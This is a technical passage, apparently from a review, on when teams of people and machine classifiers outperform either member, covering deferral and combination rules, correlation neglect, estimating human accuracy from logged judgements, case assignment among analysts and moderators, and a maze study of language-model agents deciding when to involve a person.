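Suppose the machine gives its answer a probability of 90% on half of the X-rays and 65% on the other half. Both probabilities are calibrated, so the machine is right on 77.5% of the X-rays overall. The radiologist is right on 80%. If there are two classes and she judges them equally well, the Kerrigan rule settles disagreements by following the machine when its stated probability is above 80%, and the radiologist otherwise.

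The accuracy gap limits the gain because the rule helps only if the machine's stated confidence is above 80% in some cases and below 80% in others. If its confidence never fell below 85%, the rule would never select the radiologist's answer, and the hospital would gain nothing from her. The machine's average accuracy alone doesn't determine the gain. A machine with a stated confidence of 77.5% on every X-ray would be as accurate as the one in the example, but the rule would always select the radiologist's answer and the team would stay at 80%.

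The effect of coinciding errors depends on where her 20% of mistakes fall:

| Radiologist right where machine states 90% | Radiologist right where machine states 65% | Team using the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 60% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% | 60% | 75% |

In every row, the radiologist alone is right on 80% of X-rays and the machine alone on 77.5%. If her accuracy is the same throughout, the team does five percentage points better than she does alone. If she is strong where the machine is weak, it does fifteen points better. If she struggles with the same X-rays as the machine, the team does worse than either member alone, because the rule uses her answer where she does badly and ignores it where she is perfect.

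Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved conditions under which complementarity is impossible. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes their model, which divides cases into types, each with its own error rate for the person and for the machine. The model assumes that the team's error rate on each type lies between the two. Complementarity is then impossible if both error rates are constant across types, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. The team can't do better than the better member on any type, so if the machine is at least as good as the person on every type, the team's average can't beat the machine's. The same reasoning covers constant error rates, because whoever is better on one type is better on all of them.

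All three rows of the table pass this test because the radiologist is better on one half of the X-rays and the machine is better on the other. So complementarity is possible even in the last row, although the rule misses it.

The assumption that the team's error rate lies between its members' error rates excludes some possible cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A disease affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. The probability of disease is only 6.5% after one flag, but 83.1% after two independent flags. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither the doctor nor the machine can justify treating anyone alone, but two flags together can, so the team does better than either member on the same type of patient.

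Ferrario also considers a stricter standard, which compares the team on each case with whichever member was closer to the truth on that case. This is a severe test for a hospital, which never knows in advance whose answer to a given case is better. A team that always picks one of its members' answers can at best match this standard. Averaging can beat it when the task is to estimate a number. If the truth is 100, the person says 90 and the machine says 110, the average is exactly right. For yes-or-no questions, a merged probability between the two members' probabilities cannot beat the standard under the usual losses. The Kerrigan rule can produce a probability outside that range, as when it turned 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.86.

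### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that no rule using only stated probabilities can always avoid failures like the 75% in the last row, unless the rule involves no real collaboration.

Suppose n calibrated agents each state a probability p_i that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A *collaboration strategy* is a deterministic function C that turns (p_1, ..., p_n) into yes or no. Peng and colleagues define two properties:

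- C is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting with calibrated agents.
- C is *non-collaborative* if there is one agent k whose own yes-or-no answer C always gives, as long as every p_i is strictly between 0 and 1. (If p_k is exactly one half, C can give either answer but must always give the same one.)

The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. A strategy is reliable if the team never does worse than its *worst* member, which is a very weak requirement. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent all fail to meet it in some settings.

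To prove this, Peng and colleagues take any strategy that does not always side with the same agent. For each agent k, there must be some set of stated probabilities on which the strategy contradicts k. They use this set to build a setting in which the strategy does strictly worse than k and no better than any other agent. They then combine the settings for all the agents into one in which the strategy does worse than every agent.

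The table shows why. The radiologist's 80% and the machine's 90% and 65% are calibrated in all three rows, so a rule that uses only those numbers must treat the rows alike. But the right policy in the last row is the reverse of that in the others. Settling disagreements correctly depends on how often each agent is right given *both* probabilities, and calibration only determines how often each is right given its own.

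Agents who are completely certain are an exception. If a calibrated agent states a probability of 0 or 1, it is always right, whatever the others state, so following it is safe. This allows modest teamwork, in which one member decides by default and the other overrides it only when certain it is wrong. A stated 95% is not enough, because an agent that states 95% may be right far less often than that in cases where the agents disagree.

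The theorem covers rules that can use every agent's probability for the case at hand. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes it too narrowly, as a result about rules that use only the agents' overall accuracy. The theorem rules out a guarantee of complementarity without further knowledge, but complementarity is still possible, as two rows of the table show. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that would help: knowing that the agents' errors are independent, or having data on how their predictions relate to one another and to the truth. They recommend collecting the data, because it is usually impossible to ensure that a person and a machine err independently.

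### What the rejector must find out

Learning to defer uses this kind of data. In the last row of the table, a rejector trained on past cases would learn that the radiologist is always right when the machine's stated confidence is 90%, but right only 60% of the time when it is 65%. The rejector would send her the 90% cases and leave the 65% cases to the machine. This looks perverse, but it makes the team right on 82.5% of cases, which is better than either member alone.

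Deferral also avoids the double counting that can distort a merged probability, because only one member answers each case. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rejector must instead pick the right member for each case. It does this by estimating how often the person is right within groups of similar cases. When these estimates are calibrated for the groups, and the person and the machine are never exactly tied, the rejector makes the best possible choices if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is the better judge with cases where the machine is.

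Suppose her 60% on the harder X-rays averages 80% on those from one scanner and 40% on those from another, while the machine is right on 65% of both. A rejector that doesn't use the scanner as an input sends all of these X-rays to the machine, and the team gets 65% right. One that does use it sends her those from the first scanner, and the team gets 72.5% right. The more specialised her skill, the more finely the rejector has to divide the X-rays. In the extreme case, it would have to encode nearly everything she knows, and Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the hospital might then no longer need her.

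The radiologist's skill may depend on information z that is hidden from the rejector. Suppose the machine is right on 70% of a group of X-rays, whether or not the treating doctor has written a helpful note. Half of the patients have a note, and the radiologist is right 90% of the time with it and 55% without it. A rejector with no access to the notes can use only her average of 72.5%, so it sends her all of these patients. The best policy would send her only those with notes and reach 80%. Better training on x can't recover the missing 7.5 points. The loss disappears only if z never changes who is the better judge.

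The formula Nalisnick and colleagues give for this loss compares the radiologist's accuracy given z with the machine's *average* accuracy given x. This is correct for the example with the notes but not in general. Take the earlier patients with a 30% probability of pneumonia, whose temperatures only the radiologist knew. She is right for 60% of those with a fever, which is below the machine's average of 70%, so under the formula the machine would decide these cases. But the machine answers "no pneumonia" for all of them and is right only 40% of the time. Hidden information still limits the rejector, but the size of the loss also depends on the machine's accuracy given z.

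Combination doesn't have this problem, because the radiologist's answer already reflects whatever she learned from z, but it requires her to judge every case.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When an AI assists a radiologist, she combines its prediction with her own judgment in her head. The problem of dependence is the same as with the Kerrigan rule, and she may make the same mistake of treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Economists have found it in experiments on forming beliefs and making financial decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues found it in radiologists.

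Amin and colleagues start with a decomposition that applies to any way of using advice:

loss of person alone − loss of person with machine = value of the machine's information − cost of misusing it.

"Person alone" means someone who makes the best use of her own information. The value term is how much a perfect reasoner with her information would gain from also having the machine's. The cost term measures how far her actual decisions are from those the reasoner would make with both. Advice does harm when the cost exceeds the value. The equation is exact for squared error and some other common losses.

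They then work out the cost of correlation neglect in a model where the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error. The world contains many small, equally informative clues. The person sees some of them and reports their average, and so does the machine. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's average and τ_M that of the machine's. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. If she takes the two averages as independent and weights each by its precision, her expected loss is

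1/T + 2λτ_M / T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_M.

The first part is the loss she would have if the clues were separate, and the second is the loss added by their overlap. Alone, her loss would be 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H), and the machine's would be 1 / (τ_0 + τ_M).

Setting τ_0 and τ_H to 1 and the overlap to two thirds gives the following losses:

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person who neglects overlap | Person who allows for it |
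|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak machine makes the person who neglects overlap perform worse than she would alone, because she already has most of the information in its recommendation and counts it twice. With a machine as good as she is, the team achieves complementarity despite her mistake. When the machine is better than she is, it performs better alone than with her. If the person allows for the overlap, the team outperforms both members in every row.

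Amin and colleagues derive general thresholds. If the person already has less than half of the machine's clues (λ < 1/2), advice always helps. Above half, it helps only if τ_M > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1). If λ exceeds 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)) (three quarters in this example), no machine, however good, can form a complementary team with a person who neglects correlation.

They conclude that the machine alone will eventually be the best option if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. Their model doesn't quite support this. It includes clues that the machine can never reach, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, and these cap the machine's precision. The machine alone can be the best option only if it is more precise than the person alone, so if the cap is below the person's precision, this never happens, however many of the available clues the machine collects.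 Their conclusion seems more plausible for reading images than for jobs where much of the evidence never enters a computer.

### Corrections and mistakes

A different approach leaves out the reasoning and asks only how often people follow advice. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, let c be how often the person adopts the machine's right answer when she would have been wrong alone, and w how often she adopts its wrong answer when she would have been right. Let R be the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. If their errors are independent, the team achieves complementarity when

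w/c < R < (1 − w)/(1 − c).

The left side is the condition for beating the person alone, and the right side is the condition for beating the machine. For the invented radiologist, who was 70% accurate, and her machine, which was 80% accurate, R was 4 / 2.33, or 1.71. She adopted 15 of the machine's 24 useful answers (c = 0.63) and 9 of its 14 harmful ones (w = 0.64). R was above both the left limit (1.03) and the right limit (0.95), so the team beat her but not the machine. If she had adopted only 30% of the harmful answers, the right limit would have been 1.87, which is above R, and the team would have been right on 80.8% of cases.

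Campagner and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. When they disagree, the team must side with one of them. The team beats the machine if and only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the person, and it beats the person if and only if the same is true when it sides with the machine. If the team can also reject a shared answer, then to achieve complementarity, the net gain from siding with each (times right minus times wrong) must exceed the number of correct shared answers the team rejected minus the number of wrong ones it corrected.

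This follows from subtracting one count of right answers from another, so it holds in any dataset. Like complementarity itself, it can be checked only afterwards, so its use is to show where a team went wrong.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the advice of a real or simulated machine, and then decided. The team beat both members in three. The last two columns here are calculated from the counts they published:

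| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Gave up right answer for machine's wrong one | Adopted machine's right answer over own wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 81% |
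| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 77% |

In all four failures, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, who fell short of it mainly because they rejected its correct advice in 59% to 84% of the cases where they needed it. The colitis group rejected such advice about as often and still achieved complementarity, probably because it was more accurate than its machine to begin with. When clinicians in the four failures were right and the machine was wrong, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time. These results don't fit well with the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, though seven studies of different tasks can't separate these explanations.

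### Which results need a fixed person

The conditions of Campagner and colleagues hold however people behave, because they are based on what people did. The decomposition by Amin and colleagues is almost as general. It covers any use of the advice, even foolish use, as long as the advice doesn't change what the person finds out for herself. A radiologist who stops reading the doctor's notes once she has a machine breaks that condition, because she then has less information of her own.

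Peng and colleagues' theorem applies to assistance as well as to formal merging rules, as long as the person's final answer depends only on her own probability and the machine's. They stress that even an unbiased person would face the problem. The theorem doesn't cover someone who looks at the X-ray again after a disagreement and notices something new. In the spinal study, clinicians reached the right answer in ten cases where both their first answer and the machine's had been wrong, which no rule for choosing between the two answers could have done.

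The results that predict a gain are more fragile. Nalisnick and colleagues explicitly treat both members as fixed when they work out what the rejector must know. The thresholds for correlation neglect assume that the person keeps making the same mistake with the same information, and Amin and colleagues suggest studying how people might learn to correct it. The Kerrigan rule requires that the person's confusion matrix not change after the developer estimates it.

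Hiding the machine's output isn't enough to ensure that. Suppose the radiologist knows that a machine will also read every X-ray, so she takes less care and her accuracy drops from 80% to 55%. When the machine gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and she picks the second, the hospital will still compute a probability of 0.73 that she is right, and follow her. The correct probability is now 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.27), or 0.45, so it should follow the machine. Her errors are still independent of the machine's, and the rule fails only because her old records no longer reflect her accuracy.

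## Estimating human performance from recorded judgements

Every rule for dividing cases between a person and a machine needs an estimate of how often the person is right on a given kind of case. Developers nearly always base this estimate on judgements that people made before the system existed. The alternative is to build the system first and watch people use it, which is slow and, in a hospital, possibly dangerous.

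### When an answer is worth its price

A radiologist's time costs money, so a hospital should ask for her opinion only if it expects the answer to improve the final decision by more than the asking costs. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, turned this principle into a rule that a system can apply case by case. Let u(a, y) be the value of giving the final answer a when the truth is y, and let c be the cost of asking. The system should ask when

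E_h{ max_a E[u(a, y) | x, h] } − max_a E[u(a, y) | x] > c.

The term before the minus sign is the value of the best answer the system can give with the radiologist's judgement. It is averaged over all the judgements she might give, because the system must decide whether to ask her before it receives her judgement. The term after the minus sign is the value of the best answer the system can give alone. The difference is the *value of information*.

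In the earlier example, the machine gives each patient a 30% probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist reports pneumonia in 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Without her, the machine's answer is "no pneumonia", which is right 70% of the time. She reports pneumonia in 31% of these patients, which raises their probability to 77% and changes the answer to yes. For the other 69%, the probability falls to 9% and the answer stays no. With her opinion, the final answer is right 87% of the time, a gain of 17 percentage points, so the hospital should ask her if it values her time at less than 0.17 of a correct diagnosis.

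Now suppose the machine gives a 2% probability of pneumonia. If she reports pneumonia, the probability rises only to 14% and the best answer is still no, so her opinion has no value here, although she is right about 90% of the time. But if the hospital regards a missed pneumonia as nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should act on any probability above 10%, so her report would change the decision. Asking her then reduces the expected loss, measured in false alarms, from 0.18 to 0.13 per patient, which is worthwhile if the hospital values her time at less than the difference.

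Under the deferral rule her answer is final, so handing her the 2% patients would lower accuracy from 98% to about 90%. The rule for asking instead lets the system disregard an unconvincing answer, so the value of asking, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. This holds only if the system's probabilities are right, and it has to estimate all of them from records.

### Training on logged answers

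Wilder and colleagues trained three neural networks for this purpose. The first uses x to predict the truth, the second uses x to predict the person's answer, and the third uses both x and the person's answer to predict the truth. They also calibrated the networks' outputs, because an expected gain computed from inaccurate probabilities is unreliable.

A developer can train the three separately and then apply the rule. Wilder and colleagues compared this with training all three together for the team's total loss, which is the classification error plus the cost of asking. To do so, they replaced the yes-or-no choice of whether to ask with a number q between 0 and 1. They also tried a simpler design that skips the explicit calculation of value and uses the person's answer as it stands. Its loss on a case is

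loss(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q.

When q is close to 1, the machine's prediction m hardly affects the loss, so the network can concentrate on the cases it keeps.

They tested both designs on two sets of records. The first came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes. The training set had 10,000 galaxies and the test set 4,000. The person's answer was a single volunteer's label, and the truth was the consensus of more than thirty volunteers. The second set, from the CAMELYON16 competition, had 127 microscope slides of lymph nodes from women with a history of breast cancer. A panel of pathologists had looked for cancer in them under realistic time pressure, and a pathologist with unlimited time had supplied the truth. For each slide, the researchers drew the person's answer from the panel's answers.

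Wilder and colleagues report that the resulting teams outperformed both the people and the machines. Joint training helped more when the networks were simpler. On the galaxies, it cut the total loss of the value-of-information system by 39% with the simplest networks and 9% with a larger network, averaged over a range of query costs. On the slides, the average reduction was 4.5% with the simplest networks and almost nothing with the largest. In five of the nine configurations they list, joint training did slightly worse than separate training at one or more query costs, although they say it always did at least as well.

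Charusaie and colleagues later proved that this dependence on simplicity should be expected. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. In the worst case, training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error. With well-chosen families, it adds no more than the rejector's VC dimension divided by d. Ignoring the person while training a very flexible classifier therefore adds little error, although her help may still be needed afterwards.

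Joint training also helped more when one kind of error counted as worse than another. When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, joint training reduced the simpler design's loss by up to 10% in a setting where it had previously made no difference.

The slides are the clearest example of a machine adapting to people. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that contained 10% of the slides. In that region, the separately trained machine was wrong on 29% of the slides and the jointly trained machine on none. But the jointly trained machine made more errors than the other in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The theory of deferral predicts this pattern. However, 10% of the 127 slides is only about 13, which is little evidence about where pathologists go wrong, and the overall reduction in loss was only 2%.

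"The person" in these tests is also a composite, because the system learned how well an average volunteer or panel member performs. A hospital that hires a particular pathologist needs an estimate of her own performance.

### What the records can establish

Judgements people recorded without a machine's help are good evidence of whether the person and the machine fail on different cases. Bondi and colleagues checked this before their experiment, using old labels for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers judged correctly whether an animal was present 96.1% of the time, and the machine 97.2%. A hypothetical perfect rejector, which always chose the correct answer when either gave it, would have reached 99.4%, so there was room for a team to beat both. The volunteer and the machine were both wrong on the other 0.6% of photographs. If their errors had been independent,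 that figure would have been only about 0.1%, so they erred on the same photographs far more often than chance would explain.

The perfect rejector is a generous benchmark because it counts lucky guesses. If a machine is right 80% of the time and a person answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the perfect rejector scores 90%, although a real rejector could gain nothing from the coin.

A sounder approach is to estimate how much a perfect reasoner would gain from seeing both the human and the AI decisions instead of only one set. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) did this with several image classifiers and a set of human judgements, and found that every classifier captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions had left unexploited. The human decisions also contained information that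 each classifier's decisions lacked, which suggests that the people had seen something missing from the training data.

People may judge differently in the team than they did in the records. Wilder and colleagues used logged answers to simulate human responses, but Bondi and colleagues point out that the people who gave those answers did not know they were part of a human-AI team. Volunteers working with the jointly trained system would also face a harder mix of galaxies than the one in the records, because the system asked less often about the easy class that made up over 70% of them.

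### How many judgements it takes

Even if people never changed, a developer would still need enough records to measure them. Suppose she has 64 of a radiologist's past judgements on some group of X-rays, and the radiologist's true accuracy on that group is 80%. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The developer will usually see a figure somewhere between 70% and 90%.

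Whether a standard error of 5 points is small enough depends on how close the machine's accuracy is to the radiologist's. If the machine is right on 70% of the group, it will wrongly appear more accurate than the radiologist in the records only about 2% of the time. But if the radiologist's true accuracy is 72%, this will happen about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 25 times as many judgements, or 1,600. With twenty groups of X-rays, each radiologist would have to make 32,000 judgements. A neural network doesn't divide cases into explicit groups, but it must still learn how the person's accuracy varies with x from a limited number of answers.

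This noise also makes the expected benefit of deferral look too large. Suppose the radiologist and the machine are both 80% accurate in every one of many groups, so deferral can't improve accuracy. The developer has 64 of the radiologist's judgements per group and defers to her in the groups where her recorded accuracy is higher than the machine's. By chance alone, this will be about half the groups, and in those her recorded accuracy will be higher by about 4 points on average. If the developer estimates the team's accuracy from the same records, the estimate will show an overall gain of about 2 points that doesn't exist. The developer can avoid this error by testing the rejector on judgements that weren't used to build it, but that requires collecting even more judgements.

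Public data of this kind are scarce. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) identified only two real datasets suitable for training a system that assigns cases among several people. One had 4,374 chest X-rays with judgements from 22 experts. The other had 1,471 tweets, which 170 crowdworkers had checked for hate speech and offensive language. Each crowdworker had judged 87 tweets on average, which is barely enough to estimate their overall accuracy and too few to estimate how it varies between kinds of tweet.

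### Needing fewer answers

A hospital usually has far more X-rays with a known diagnosis than X-rays that a particular radiologist has also judged. This favours training in two steps, because the classifier can learn from all the diagnoses and only the rejector needs the radiologist's answers. Charusaie and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs with Mozannar and Sontag's simulated person, who knew only five of the ten classes. When the person had labelled only a small share of the images, the two-step method beat joint training, which could use only that share. Training the joint method on the remaining images first helped, but it still did worse than the two-step method when the person had labelled few images. The advantage of adapting the classifier to the person can therefore disappear when the developer has few of her answers.

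The developer can also choose which questions to ask. Suppose a radiologist reads every X-ray correctly up to some level of difficulty and gets every one above it wrong. The developer can order a thousand X-rays by difficulty and ask about the middle one. If the radiologist gets it right, the limit lies in the harder half, so the developer next asks about the middle of that half. This takes about ten questions to find the limit, whereas random questions would take hundreds to find it as precisely.

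Charusaie and colleagues generalised this idea in a method called Disagreement on Disagreements. The developer starts with a family of candidate rules for predicting when the person errs. In each round, she asks the person only about cases where the remaining rules give different predictions, then drops the rules whose predictions were wrong. She uses one of the remaining rules to predict the person's errors on cases the person has never seen, and trains the classifier and rejector on those predictions. If ε is the error she will tolerate, the number of answers she needs grows with log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε)/ε² in their analysis of randomly chosen cases. Halving ε therefore adds a fixed number of questions instead of more than quadrupling the total.

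The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The smaller one requires that some candidate rule predict the person's errors perfectly and that some classifier and rejector make no errors. Random questions would also do better under these assumptions. More seriously, the radiologist with 80% accuracy doesn't fit the first assumption. If she is right on 80% of X-rays that look identical to the machine, no rule based on x can predict which ones she will get wrong. Choosing the questions well can help find where her skill changes, but within a uniform group the standard error after 64 answers is still 5 percentage points.

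The method's only trial used artificial data with a single feature between 0 and 1. The simulated person was always right when the feature was below 0.3 and always wrong when it was above. The method reached a given error with fewer human answers, as expected when the data fit its assumptions exactly. Charusaie and colleagues think they can extend the theory to people whose errors are less predictable.

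Often the developer can't choose which questions each person judges and has to work with the existing records. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) cites a method, *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), that is designed for such missing annotations and also controls how work is distributed. Gaps in the records are easiest to handle if they are random. In a hospital where colleagues bring their hardest X-rays to the senior radiologist, her record may look worse than a beginner's, and a rejector without information about the difficulty of those X-rays would send her fewer of them.

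Records of past actions, such as the interest rates lenders offered, are hardest to learn from when everyone has always made the same choice for a certain kind of case. Gao and colleagues propose treating such consistency as a sign of expertise, since people who all agree may well know something. But the agreement could also be an untested shared habit, and the records would look the same either way.

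### People the system has never met

A system fitted to one group of radiologists has no records for one who joins later. The usual remedy is to assume that the new radiologist resembles people already in the data and to use a small number of her answers to identify which ones.

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) estimates people's performance using annotator profiles. It takes 20 labels for each true class from each person in the training data, arranges them in a fixed order, and groups people who make similar mistakes, such as frequently taking horses for deer or birds for planes. Each group becomes a profile. For each profile, it estimates how often people give each label to each true class, generates extra artificial labels with the same pattern, and trains a separate model on them. A newcomer first labels a small set of images with known answers (200 in the CIFAR-10 tests). The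 system then assigns the newcomer to the closest profile and uses that profile's model from then on.

This is combination rather than deferral, because the newcomer labels every case and the model then produces the final answer from the image and her label. Pitawela and colleagues report that these answers were consistently more accurate than those of the individual people and of leading earlier methods. But the comparison with individuals favours the system, because it accepts a newcomer only if the underlying classifier did better than she did on the initial images. The comparison can therefore show augmentation but not complementarity.

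The approach also assumes that a person's mistakes depend only on the true class. It therefore cannot distinguish a radiologist who misses pneumonia mainly in blurred images from one who misses it equally often but at random. The system will also assign a radiologist to the nearest profile even if nobody in the training data makes similar errors.

Pitawela and colleagues describe two deferral methods that work differently. L2D-Pop trains the rejector on many people so that it can adapt to a new person from a few of her answers, but it assumes that every person in the training data labelled every case. EA-L2D builds a Bayesian model of expert behaviour that doesn't require training data from each specific expert. All of these methods need less data about each person because they assume more about her in advance.

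### When there are too few people

The rule for asking treats the cost c as given, but a clinic often has a fixed number of reading hours instead. It can then rank cases by the expected gain from handing them over and work down the list until the hours run out. In effect, c is the gain from the last case that fits. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that this ranking gives the best fixed assignment for a set of past cases whose outcomes are all known. It also shows that the best assignment of past cases does not determine the best rule for new cases, whose gains the clinic has to estimate.

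When several people share the work, the clinic also has to decide who gets which case. Alves and colleagues built a test of this from one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst's chance of error varied with the details of the application and, for many of them, with the machine's fraud score. For one month's applications, the machine declined the highest-scoring 5% in each batch, passed the next highest to analysts, up to a limit, and accepted the rest.

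They compared three ways of assigning the applications to analysts. The simplest was random. The other two used a model of each analyst's errors, trained on earlier months in which only one analyst had judged each application. One gave each application in turn to the best analyst still free, while the other looked for the best assignment of the whole batch. The figures below are total losses, in which a missed fraud counts about 19 times as much as a wrongly declined customer. The machine alone had a loss of 918.

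| Team | Random assignment | Modelled, one at a time | Modelled, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard analysts | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Analysts who rely on few details | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Analysts biased against older customers | 712 | 712 | 682 |
| Analysts who follow the machine's score | 814 | 905 | 784 |

These figures are for batches of 5,000 applications, of which the analysts could judge half. The simulated people improved on the machine in every arrangement, but in the mixed team, modelling each analyst did worse than assigning applications at random. Alves and colleagues suggest that the model estimated the analysts' errors on fraud poorly because fraud was so rare in the training data. The 64 judgements raised the same problem. Modelling the whole batch helped only when the team's errors followed a simpler pattern.

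The analysts in the last row, who followed the machine's score, were about as accurate individually as the others, but they reduced the loss least. Their errors coincided with the machine's, so giving them cases where the machine's score was uncertain added less new information. Alves and colleagues built these habits into the simulation, so the results show the effects of such habits, not how common they are among real analysts.

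Fixed limits per batch do not account for time. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so a review that comes after everyone has read it prevents no harm. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's report of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or roughly four million posts per reviewer each month. In the paper's model, the machine sorts posts into types, decides at once whether to keep or remove each one, and may also put it in a queue for review.

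Many platforms send a post for review if its expected harm is close to the threshold for removal. Lykouris and Weng show why this can waste reviewers' time. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 per hour and the other half do the same amount of good. These posts are exactly at the threshold, but without review the platform loses an average of only 0.05 per hour on each. Of another type, 95% of posts do good of 1 per hour and 5% do harm of 9 per hour. These are clearly worth keeping on average, but keeping them all loses an average of 0.45 per hour on each, so reviewing one of them is worth nine times as much.

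Their rule multiplies this hourly loss by the time the post will be visible and by a weight the platform chooses, then compares the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1 and posts visible for ten hours, the result is 0.5 for the borderline posts, which enter only an empty queue, and 4.5 for the others, which enter with up to four similar posts ahead of them. A longer queue therefore requires a larger loss for a post to enter. If the platform relies only on the machine or only on people, its average shortfall from an ideal benchmark grows in proportion to the longest time that posts stay visible. Under their rule, the shortfall grows with the square root of that time, and they prove that no deterministic policy can improve on this.

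A review also produces a label that improves the machine's decisions about later posts of the same type. The value-of-information rule counts only the benefit to the current case, so it sends too few posts for review while the machine is still learning. Lykouris and Weng correct for this by reserving one priority place in the queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative.

Their reviewers, however, always see the true harm of a post. The number of reviewers varies over time, but a long queue never makes them less accurate. If people judge less accurately under pressure, a system that adds posts to the queue whenever the expected gain looks high enough will reduce that gain.

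### Agents that involve a person

In all these systems, a trained rule decides when to involve a person. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can decide this themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Takes the Lead?* that how often an agent turns to a person is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that rarely does so may be competent or overconfident, and one that often does may be making use of a better-placed partner or may be unable to do the task.

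To distinguish between these explanations, they used a maze in which an agent and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the agent moved its own figure, told the person which way to move, or let the person choose. The researchers varied the starting positions so that the agent's route was two moves shorter, the person's route was two moves shorter, or the routes were equal. They also tested each model alone in similar mazes. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved nearly all of them, while Command R solved 22%.

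The three stronger models almost always moved their own figure first when they had no disadvantage. When the person's route was shorter, they involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves. But Command R involved the person at about the same rate wherever the figures stood. The 480 games had only four human players, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and Li and colleagues treat their comparisons as descriptive.

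The maze tests only part of what an agent needs to ask well. The agent had the complete map and both positions, while the person saw only the area around her own figure, so she knew nothing about the route that the agent didn't. On the first move, no model ever let her choose the direction. The agents used her help because her figure was better placed, and they could work out that advantage by counting squares. An agent deciding whether to ask a doctor about a patient has to estimate what the doctor knows and how often she is right, which the maze does not test.

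## Experiments in which people see the machine's recommendation

Researchers run assistance experiments to learn what people do when they can see a machine's prediction, such as radiologists who see one next to an X-ray. Records of unaided work don't contain this information. In these experiments, some people judge a set of cases alone and others judge the same cases with the machine's output on the screen. The researchers score both groups and the machine by itself, and these three scores are enough to check for both complementarity and augmentation.

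### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023, following a plan they registered in advance. A paper qualified if it described an original experiment and reported how well the people and the machine each did alone and how well they did together, with enough statistical detail to calculate an effect. This rule excludes tasks that people and machines can only do together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effects, because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

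Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a tendency of small samples to exaggerate. Suppose people score 70% on average alone and 76% with the machine, and the standard deviation is 10 points. Then g is about 0.6. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same improvement would give a g of about 1.2, so g can't be read as a number of percentage points. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

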